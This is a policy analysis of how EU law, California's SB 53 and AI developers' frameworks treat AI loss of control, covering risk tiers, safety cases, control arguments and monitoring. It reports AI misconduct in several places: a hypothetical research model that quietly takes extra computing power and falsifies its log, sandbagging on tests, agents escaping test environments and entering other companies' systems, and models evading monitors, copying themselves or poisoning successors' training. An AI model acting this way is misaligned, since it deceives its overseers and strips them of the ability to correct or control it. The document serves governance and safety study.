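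The company next builds a risk model, which traces the path from the start of a scenario to the harm. For the fault to reach a successor, the AI model must be inclined to seek extra resources, be able to obtain them, be able to falsify the log, and go unnoticed until the next training run. The company can use this path to decide what to test and where a safeguard could interrupt the scenario. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It can give a numerical range, but the Code also accepts a label such as "moderate", so a reader may be unable to tell whether two companies mean the same thing by it.

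The company must then evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art. It must test propensities and affordances where they bear on the risk, and include open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. It must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the company searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe. The second exemption requires the model to score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that add no material risk, so it should seldom apply to a new frontier model.

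The company compares the results with its risk tiers. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. METR's template has two tiers for loss of control:

- A model reaches the AI research tier if it can complete, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the pace of researchers' work. METR's concern is that AI progress could then feed on itself and outrun oversight.
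- A model reaches the sabotage tier if it could defeat the company's internal safeguards, for example by subverting its monitors, corrupting safety research, making its successors misaligned without anyone noticing, or keeping unauthorised copies of itself running on company machines.

The first tier, on research, is easier to measure than the second. A company can time experts on a set of projects and see how many the model finishes, but it can't have a model try to corrupt a real successor and count how often it succeeds. METR acknowledges that its descriptions don't always explain how to measure a tier. The research tier is also only indirectly about control, because an obedient model could reach it and a disobedient one could fall short. If a company's model has already passed both tiers, the company has to define a higher one and estimate when the model will reach it.

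Besides setting risk tiers, the company must state its acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it considers the risk acceptable, and include a safety margin for flawed tests and for safeguards that a model might get round. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not continue to develop, sell or use the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. SB 53 contains no comparable rule. But the company writes the criteria and judges its own model against them, so it decides how strict the rule is unless the regulator objects.

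METR's template shows what the safeguards might be. Before staff use a model in the research tier, the company would limit the model's access, log and oversee its changes to code and data, and test whether it can get round these restrictions. The company would also prepare a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model will not sabotage the company) and have its governance board and an outside organisation approve it. Good records of the research model's activity might well have exposed the missing log entry long before the electricity bill did.

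The process ends in a Model Report, which the company must give to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the company has to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report includes the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, the limits of the safeguards, and available reports from outside evaluators. It also describes how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

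A company must update the report if something materially undermines its justification, such as a near miss involving the same model or a similar one. It must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models on the market. The conditions under which the company says its justification would fail may be the most useful part of the report. If the research company had written "this argument assumes that the model's logs are accurate", discovering the false log would have obliged it to reconsider the argument.

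### What stays with the AI Office

The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. It also receives the full Model Report, except anything national security law forbids the company to share. On request, it can see further documents on the model's design, evaluations and safeguards.

The public gets much less. Companies publish summaries of the framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove whatever would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Model Report summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, so companies can keep the random samples and the detailed justification confidential.

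In California, by contrast, a large developer must publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessments whether or not publication would reduce any risk, but it need not justify its conclusions to the state in as much detail as the EU requires. European officials can therefore examine an argument about loss of control that Californian officials may never see, though the public has a weaker right to the summary under European law.

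METR's template would go beyond the Code by having a company announce publicly that a model had reached the sabotage tier and describe the risks and safeguards, even if the company had never released the model.

### The first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules through the AI Office. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require corrective measures. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. In September, after a series of incidents involving escaped AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not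 previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's is probably more reliable because his firm represents model providers. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies.

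The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether they were binding. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. It also describes a kind of simple request that companies need not answer, though they can be fined for a misleading reply, but it discusses that rule in connection with AI systems rather than general-purpose models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that every company had replied.

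Virkkunen also disclosed that on 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about incidents in which their agents escaped test environments and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

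Both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires. Virkkunen said that the Commission nevertheless lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The reason she gave was that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty cannot fix that by itself. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August questions and that Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible.

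An investigation would have to address whether the Act covers testing, which is when the escapes happened. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Act. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Code supports her, since signatories accept that they should assess risks during development, before a model reaches the market. But the Code is voluntary and only interprets the Act, so it can't extend the Act to activity that the legislature exempted. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could hold a company to account for a test escape only by tying it to a model on the market, for example by arguing that the escape undermined that model's risk assessment.

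Staffing also limits enforcement, since a Model Report that runs to hundreds of pages does little good if nobody has time to question it. About 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement, Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Tech Policy Press. She wants them to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" has occurred. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

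### Europe and California compared

| | European Union (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades control in a single incident, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage foreseeable |
| Scenario duty | Signatories must write scenarios for loss of control | None |
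| Internal use | The framework covers it, but a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market | The framework covers it, and the state receives summaries of any assessments, by default every three months |
| Reader | The AI Office sees the full documents; the public sees summaries where necessary | The public sees the framework and system card; the state alone sees the internal-use summaries |
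| Sanction | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall | A lawsuit by the attorney general; no power to block a model |

California requires more than the Union does on publication and internal use. The model in the earlier example worked inside a company from March to May, switched off a log and never went on sale. Under the Code, its developer should have tested it at set points during development and used it only if the risk was acceptable. But the developer would not have to submit a Model Report, and could keep its findings to itself unless the AI Office asked for them or the company had a similar model on the market whose report now needed correcting. California would have received a summary of the company's risk assessment, if the company had done an assessment and kept to the three-month schedule. Neither system guarantees that an official would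 learn that the log was switched off, although the Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

### China and South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. These duties could cover loss of control, but the Act does not mention it or specifically require companies to address it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, warns that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services are binding, but they deal mainly with content, training data and users' rights, and do not require developers to explain how they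 would keep a model under control.

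## When do companies' own frameworks treat a model as able to escape control?

California and the European Union largely let each company decide when a model might escape control. Companies explain how they decide in their safety frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI each keep their own policy in addition to the documents they write for regulators.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the European Code. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with statutory definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate compliance frameworks. California requires large developers to follow their own statutory frameworks, so the attorney general would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears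 only in a voluntary policy.

The documents also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as an example of severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An escape that killed 200 people would therefore count under the first but not the second. Anthropic's policy concerns harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

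In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had apparently not published the rewrite by early December, so the April 2025 version still seems to be in force. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the highest level of danger. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might already meet the Critical threshold for hacking.

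### Anthropic's threshold for sabotage

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds, including one for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system meets this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on its own. Together these must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

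The sabotage need not itself be catastrophic. Anthropic mainly has in mind models that AI companies use extensively in their own work and that could manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence about their safety. The threshold depends on a model's use and access as well as its ability. The invented research model that took extra computing power and hid it from its log might therefore have met the threshold once its company gave it access to code and computers, but would not have met it in a sealed test environment.

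Anthropic decides whether a model has reached the threshold by asking whether it could commit sabotage if directed to, regardless of whether it is inclined to. The model's inclinations matter afterwards, when the company has to explain why sabotage is unlikely.

Anthropic commits to describing its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in its risk reports. It recommends a stricter rule for the whole industry, under which a developer would have to make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first that argument could rest simply on what the model cannot do. Later it would probably have to combine evidence from limits on the model's access, tests of whether it can commit sabotage unnoticed, monitoring of its use inside the company, and signs that it has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard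 but will not guarantee it, partly because models may become able to detect and manipulate the tests.

### Why Anthropic turned to recurring reports

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to safeguards that would reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that approach and dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

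The policy gives two reasons. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also could not specify far in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. The policy therefore calls for an argument based on the evidence available at the time instead of a fixed list of safeguards.

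A risk report suits misalignment better than a single pass-or-fail test. Suppose a company clears a model in March, doubles the number of staff who use it in May, and gives it permission to change training code in June. A capability test would give the same result in all three months, but a report written in June would have to cover the new access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, separately assesses what the models could do covertly, how likely they are to be misaligned, and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

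Outsiders can no longer tell as easily when Anthropic has failed to act, because its plan for the sabotage threshold consists of reporting. If a policy requires a safeguard at a threshold, a reader can check whether the safeguard is in place, but with a report the reader has to judge the quality of an argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

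A separate threshold covers the automation of research, and Anthropic defines it more exactly. Its models would meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They would also meet it if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and two such years give

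9 × 9 = 81

so progress at twice the speed is an 81-fold gain in a year, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic compares the observed rate both with what it would have expected and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work.

Reaching this threshold brings heavier duties than reaching the sabotage threshold. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports. It warns that by then AI systems might be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so reviewers should consider whether the systems have tampered with it. The company admits that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

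On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework. The item was AI-written and drew on only the headline and opening of the Financial Times article, so it is weak evidence about which part was activated.

### OpenAI's safeguards depend on hacking ability

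In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which a model could significantly increase existing dangers, and a Critical threshold, at which it could create new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

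OpenAI does not include escaping control among the three categories it fully tracks. It places the closest abilities in "research categories", which it studies but does not yet measure for every release. These include a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, deliberately underperform in tests, undermine safeguards, and survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a fully tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its threat models for autonomy and self-replication were not yet mature enough for full tracking.

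OpenAI's framework instead requires safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches High in the cybersecurity category, before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI reasons that a model that is good at hacking and can work for long periods on its own might get past its sandbox or monitoring system. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

OpenAI requires only security controls when a model reaches High in self-improvement, although it describes that category as a challenge for human control. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) points out that only cyber capability triggers safeguards against misalignment. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a wider rule as a "potential response", under which it would require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that can act autonomously over long periods and reaches High in any tracked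 category. How these provisions fit together was later disputed.

Linking loss of control to hacking ability covers a model that breaks out of its container, but a model can do harm without breaking out. A model doing AI research with permission to edit training code could use that permission alone to skew its successor's training. It would need judgement about machine learning and some skill at concealment, neither of which is a cybersecurity capability. Self-improvement capability would be a more natural trigger for this case.

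When safeguards against misalignment are due, OpenAI has to support one or more of five claims for each plausible route to severe harm:

- The model cannot carry out such tasks on its own.
- It applies human values consistently, even in unfamiliar situations.
- It follows instructions consistently, and those instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect and stop a harmful action.
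- The system's design denies the model the access it would need.

The first claim is about capability, the second and third about propensity, and the last two about the setting. OpenAI's safeguards therefore cover all three parts of the danger, even though capability alone determines when they are required.

The framework's appendix suggests evidence for each claim. Staff could test oversight by training a deliberately hostile model, or playing the part of one, and measuring how often monitors catch it. They could test containment by checking whether the model can bypass a simpler version of the real security controls. One possible safeguard is an uneditable log of everything a model does, which would have shown the extra computing power that the research model left out of its own record.

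OpenAI presents these as illustrations, and according to the critique, the framework mostly doesn't specify how much assurance a safeguard must provide. A safeguard that catches 60% of hostile actions would support a very different conclusion from one that catches 99.9%. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the evidence is sufficient, but company leadership decides, and can do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse leadership's decision.

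### The tiers OpenAI wrote for regulators

The *Frontier Governance Framework* does treat loss of control as a risk in its own right. OpenAI's definition combines the European Code's wording with California's. The company then sets three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. It deceives only in narrow situations where testers have heavily prompted it to.
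- **Tier 2:** The model does sustained work about as well as an expert. It can reliably evade detection, including by systems that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.
- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and it attaches no particular safeguards to them. Instead, a general rule bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable until the company adds protections. OpenAI must write down why it accepts the risk and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification.

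Tier 3 is hard to apply because the company is supposed to classify the model from test results, but the tier describes a model that the company's monitoring can no longer judge. OpenAI partly deals with this by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. A company would need to apply this rule early for Tier 3, because once a model can hide from every monitor, the tests that might have raised doubts may already look reassuring.

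The framework is also vague about internal models. OpenAI applies its risk assessments to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones that might circumvent oversight. It does not say which cases, and SB 53 sets no standard of detail that would require it to.

OpenAI has described a different trigger since July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

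In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results of its attempts.) These rules depend on where the model is and what the company is about to do with it, so they apply even if the model scores below every capability threshold. OpenAI published them as blog posts and guidelines, and said that month that it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices.

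### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, sets levels for instrumental reasoning, meaning a model's ability to work out covert steps towards a goal. A model reaches level 1 when it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that without further safeguards the company cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. It reaches level 2 when the company cannot rule this out even with automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind proposes such monitoring for level 1 and treats the safeguards for level 2 as a research problem.

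The 2025 revision also addressed models that might interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down. Google DeepMind extended its rules for models that can greatly accelerate AI research, rather than scoring resistance to shutdown separately. It did so because such models could act without direction and would probably work inside the company's own development process. These models need a safety case review before a large internal deployment as well as before release.

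In its 2025 framework, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, wrote threat scenarios that could lead to them, and assessed whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario. It applied this method only to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons, but has since added outcomes and threat scenarios for loss of control. Scenarios have an advantage for loss of control because they can specify what the model has access to and who is monitoring it. But the 2025 test of whether a model "uniquely enables" a scenario assumes a human attacker who lacks some ability, so it doesn't fit a rogue model acting on its own.

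xAI came closest to a threshold for propensity. Its framework of August 2025 relied on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to state something it otherwise appears to believe is false. xAI would deploy a model if it was dishonest in fewer than half the cases. The rule is clear and an outsider can repeat the test, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. A low score would not settle the matter either, because honesty in short exchanges is only loosely related to whether a model would disable a monitor during a month of research.

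Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks of February 2025 track capabilities related to escaping control. Microsoft's tracks advanced autonomy, and Amazon's tracks the ability to automate AI research.

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Framework | Rogue-AI scenario | What triggers action | Evidence | What must follow |
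|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Capability together with heavy reliance and access | Capability tests, alignment assessments, monitoring | An account in the risk reports |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | A misaligned model circumvents oversight and causes severe harm | High cyber capability | Capability tests, then tests of the safeguards | Misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment |
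| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Three capability tiers, mostly exploratory | Capability tests and expert judgement | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model undermines human control or resists shutdown | Levels of instrumental reasoning; ability to accelerate AI research | Tests of situational awareness, stealth and research ability | Monitoring of reasoning; safety case review, including for large internal deployments |
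| Meta, 2025 framework with later additions | Loss-of-control outcomes, reached through threat scenarios | Ability to bring about a scenario | Threat modelling and capability tests | Safeguards according to the level of risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Loss of control linked to dishonesty | A dishonesty rate of one half or more | The MASK benchmark | No deployment above the limit |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Advanced autonomy | High or critical risk level | Capability tests | Review and safeguards before deployment |
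| Amazon, February 2025 | Fully automated AI research | Ability to replace human researchers | Capability tests | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |

### Why capability is a poor trigger for misalignment

Capability thresholds were designed for misuse, where someone will eventually ask a model to do whatever harm it can. A rogue model can cause harm without being asked, so the danger also depends on how often it tends to act against its instructions and how much it is allowed to access.

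A rough calculation shows how far these can outweigh ability:

undetected attempts = tasks × share of tasks with an attempt × share of attempts missed

A capability threshold would put two equally capable models in the same tier, even if one made many more forbidden attempts that went unnoticed. In an invented example, monitors miss a tenth of all attempts at forbidden actions. The first model makes an attempt in one task in a thousand and does 10,000 tasks a month, so it makes ten attempts and one goes unnoticed. The second makes an attempt in only one task in a million but does 100 million tasks a month, so it makes 100 attempts and ten go unnoticed. The second model is the larger problem, even though it misbehaves less often per task.

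Capability does affect the last term, because a more capable model gets past more monitors. It also affects how much damage each attempt can do. A capability threshold therefore tracks part of the risk, but a company can quickly change the other two terms by retraining the model or giving it more work, without changing its capability score. OpenAI allows for some of this, since a significant change in how it deploys a model can trigger a new assessment, but that assessment still starts with the model's capabilities.

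Measurement is also difficult. Testers can find out whether a model is able to evade a monitor by telling it to try, but this does not show whether it would do so unprompted, because the instruction supplies the motive. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also hide its ability. OpenAI proposes finding a test that overcomes the deception, or else assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored.

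Thresholds also stop distinguishing between models once every new model has crossed them. The company then needs another way to decide which models may edit the training code.

A company could set a threshold for propensity instead, as xAI did, but the right number is hard to choose. A 1% rate of lying might be tolerable in a chatbot but disastrous in a system that runs a million experiments. The behaviour that matters most is also likely to be rare, so a test of a few thousand cases could easily miss it. The European Code makes propensities optional when companies define their risk tiers, which leaves this problem with the developer.

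### Why developers keep the thresholds

Inability is strong evidence of safety, which is the best reason for frameworks to focus on capability. A model that cannot plan for more than a few minutes will not corrupt a training run, whatever its motives, and a developer can know this without understanding them. Anthropic relies on this when it says that early arguments that a model will not commit sabotage may rest largely on its limited capabilities. Such arguments weaken as models improve, but until they fail, they are easier to check than any claim about a model's motives.

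Capability thresholds also give a company time to prepare. Capability has tended to rise from one generation of models to the next, so a developer can see that its models are nearing a threshold and build safeguards before they reach it. A change in propensity might be sudden and come without that warning. OpenAI says its two levels correspond to specific operational commitments.

At the end of November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). On this view, capability is a danger in itself because people cannot correct a system whose decisions they cannot follow. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards before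 a company passes each threshold. The first threshold would prioritize monitorability, which is how reliably people can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. Companies would therefore have to address oversight before going further, even though the thresholds are based on capability.

Common thresholds could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, because all developers would have to stop at the same point. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November.

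That requires a measure that works across companies. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains models make by reasoning step by step. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, which nobody outside the company can check.

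## How does a developer argue that its model is unlikely to go rogue?

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is incapable of serious harm has to give some other reason why the model is safe. It does this in a safety case, a type of document that safety-critical industries have long used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case covers only a specific context, because a model acceptable as a public chatbot may be unacceptable with permission to edit training code. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is tolerable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean only that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

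### Unable, contained or trustworthy

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three co-authors sorted the arguments a developer could make into types that researchers still use.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried and nothing stopped it. The evidence comes from tests of the skills a catastrophe would require, in which testers try hard to draw out everything the model can do. The argument fails if the model passes those tests or if the developer suspects it of underperforming on purpose.

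In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be dangerous if left alone, but claims that the safeguards around it would stop it. To test this, the developer has people or another model act as a hostile system and try to beat the real safeguards. The developer does not need to assume anything about the model's motives. The argument fails if the model becomes better than the testers at finding gaps, or if staff start using the model where the safeguards do not apply.

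In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. The developer needs evidence that the model behaves well in many situations, including some where it believes nobody is watching, and ideally evidence from inside the model about what drives its behaviour. Greater ability does not directly defeat this argument, but the evidence for it is the hardest to get, because a model that hides its aims behaves much like one that has no hidden aims.

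Clymer and his co-authors add deference, in which the developer relies on the judgment of AI advisers that it has good reason to believe.

Samuel Bowman led Anthropic's first attempt at such a document, which took six months and needed information from hundreds of people. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), he reports that the usual arguments from capability, alignment and control proved inadequate for today's models. Real models don't fit neatly into stages where one argument takes over when the previous one fails. Without monitoring, they could already "do a lot of quite scary things", which rules out a pure inability argument. Anthropic's reports therefore combine several partial arguments.

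### Eight ways to cause a catastrophe

Anthropic began writing these reports because its capability tests were becoming inconclusive. It had promised a full argument about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It had already committed to writing a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Version 3.0 of its policy then required company-wide reports every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

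Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and describes the position on 15 July. Its misalignment section mainly covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a system that Anthropic uses only internally and considers slightly more capable overall. California's SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to tell the public that Model 2 existed. The newsletter author thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the exercise but changed his mind because the company revealed so much that it could have kept private.

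Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They fall into four pairs:

- The model corrupts safety research, either by holding back effort across the board or by undermining particular projects.
- It helps future misaligned models, through hidden weaknesses in code or through poisoned training data.
- It escapes oversight, by copying itself to outside computers or by running undetected on the company's own.
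- It acts through other organisations, by undermining research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

Anthropic defines misalignment narrowly, as computation that can influence a model's output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the company's written account of how Claude should behave). Honest mistakes and careless code do not count.

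thezvi objects that this directs attention to deliberate sabotage. In his view, the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in mostly involved harm that was incidental to what the agents were doing, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. The invented research model is a similar case, since it has no plan to corrupt anyone's research, yet its successor could inherit its habits. Anthropic would probably call the concealment misaligned, but none of the eight pathways quite describes what happened.

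### The sum behind the rating

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm it should expect from misaligned computations after safeguards have done their work. It divides naturally arising misalignment into three groups. Some is known. Some might be unknown and pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations. Some might be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only in circumstances rare enough for training and testing to miss. For each group,

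risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent

and the three results are added together. Anthropic fills in the terms with words:

| Misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
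| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated jointly with harm, as low | Rated jointly with probability, as low | Low |

Eight claims support these entries and the overall conclusion. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping incriminating details out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. This inability argument about concealment supports most of the other claims, because the absence of observed scheming is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed it.

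That claim may not hold for long. In September Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking and at completing covert side tasks. Anthropic had found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-running strategic deception in its monitoring. thezvi also reports an admission elsewhere in the August report that training had put considerable grading pressure on the models' reasoning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable.

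Next, Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It has seen concerning behaviour, but attributes it to models trying to complete their tasks and has found no sign of hidden goals. The evidence was incomplete when Anthropic published the report, because it had not examined the transcripts of an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic still had not assessed them when it issued *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) on 9 September.

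For severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown, Anthropic offers four reasons for thinking it very unlikely:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed nothing of the kind.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were conspicuous.
- Production training is unlikely to have created a severe fault that never appeared during training.
- The company's alignment assessment, a broad set of tests of how a model tends to behave, should have found one.

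After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic became less confident in the lesson from its deliberately misaligned models. thezvi accepts the overall conclusion but finds some of the reasons hard for an outsider to judge. He also thinks the alignment assessment could be considerably weaker because models can recognize tests.

Anthropic makes similar arguments about context-dependent misalignment, with less confidence. It adds that a model would have to get a great many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight pathways. thezvi points out that the rare context that triggers misalignment might be one where the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or where it could gain a great deal, which is when misalignment could do the most damage.

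### Would the safeguards catch it?

Anthropic also relies on control safeguards, which are meant to block harmful actions before they take effect and to find signs of misbehaviour in records afterwards. For most harms that could begin inside the company, Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts, and that many of these would occur under monitoring. On this argument, the monitors would probably catch at least one attempt, and staff would respond before the damage became catastrophic.

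Repetition makes this argument stronger than it first appears. If monitors independently catch a share *p* of attempts, then over *n* attempts

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

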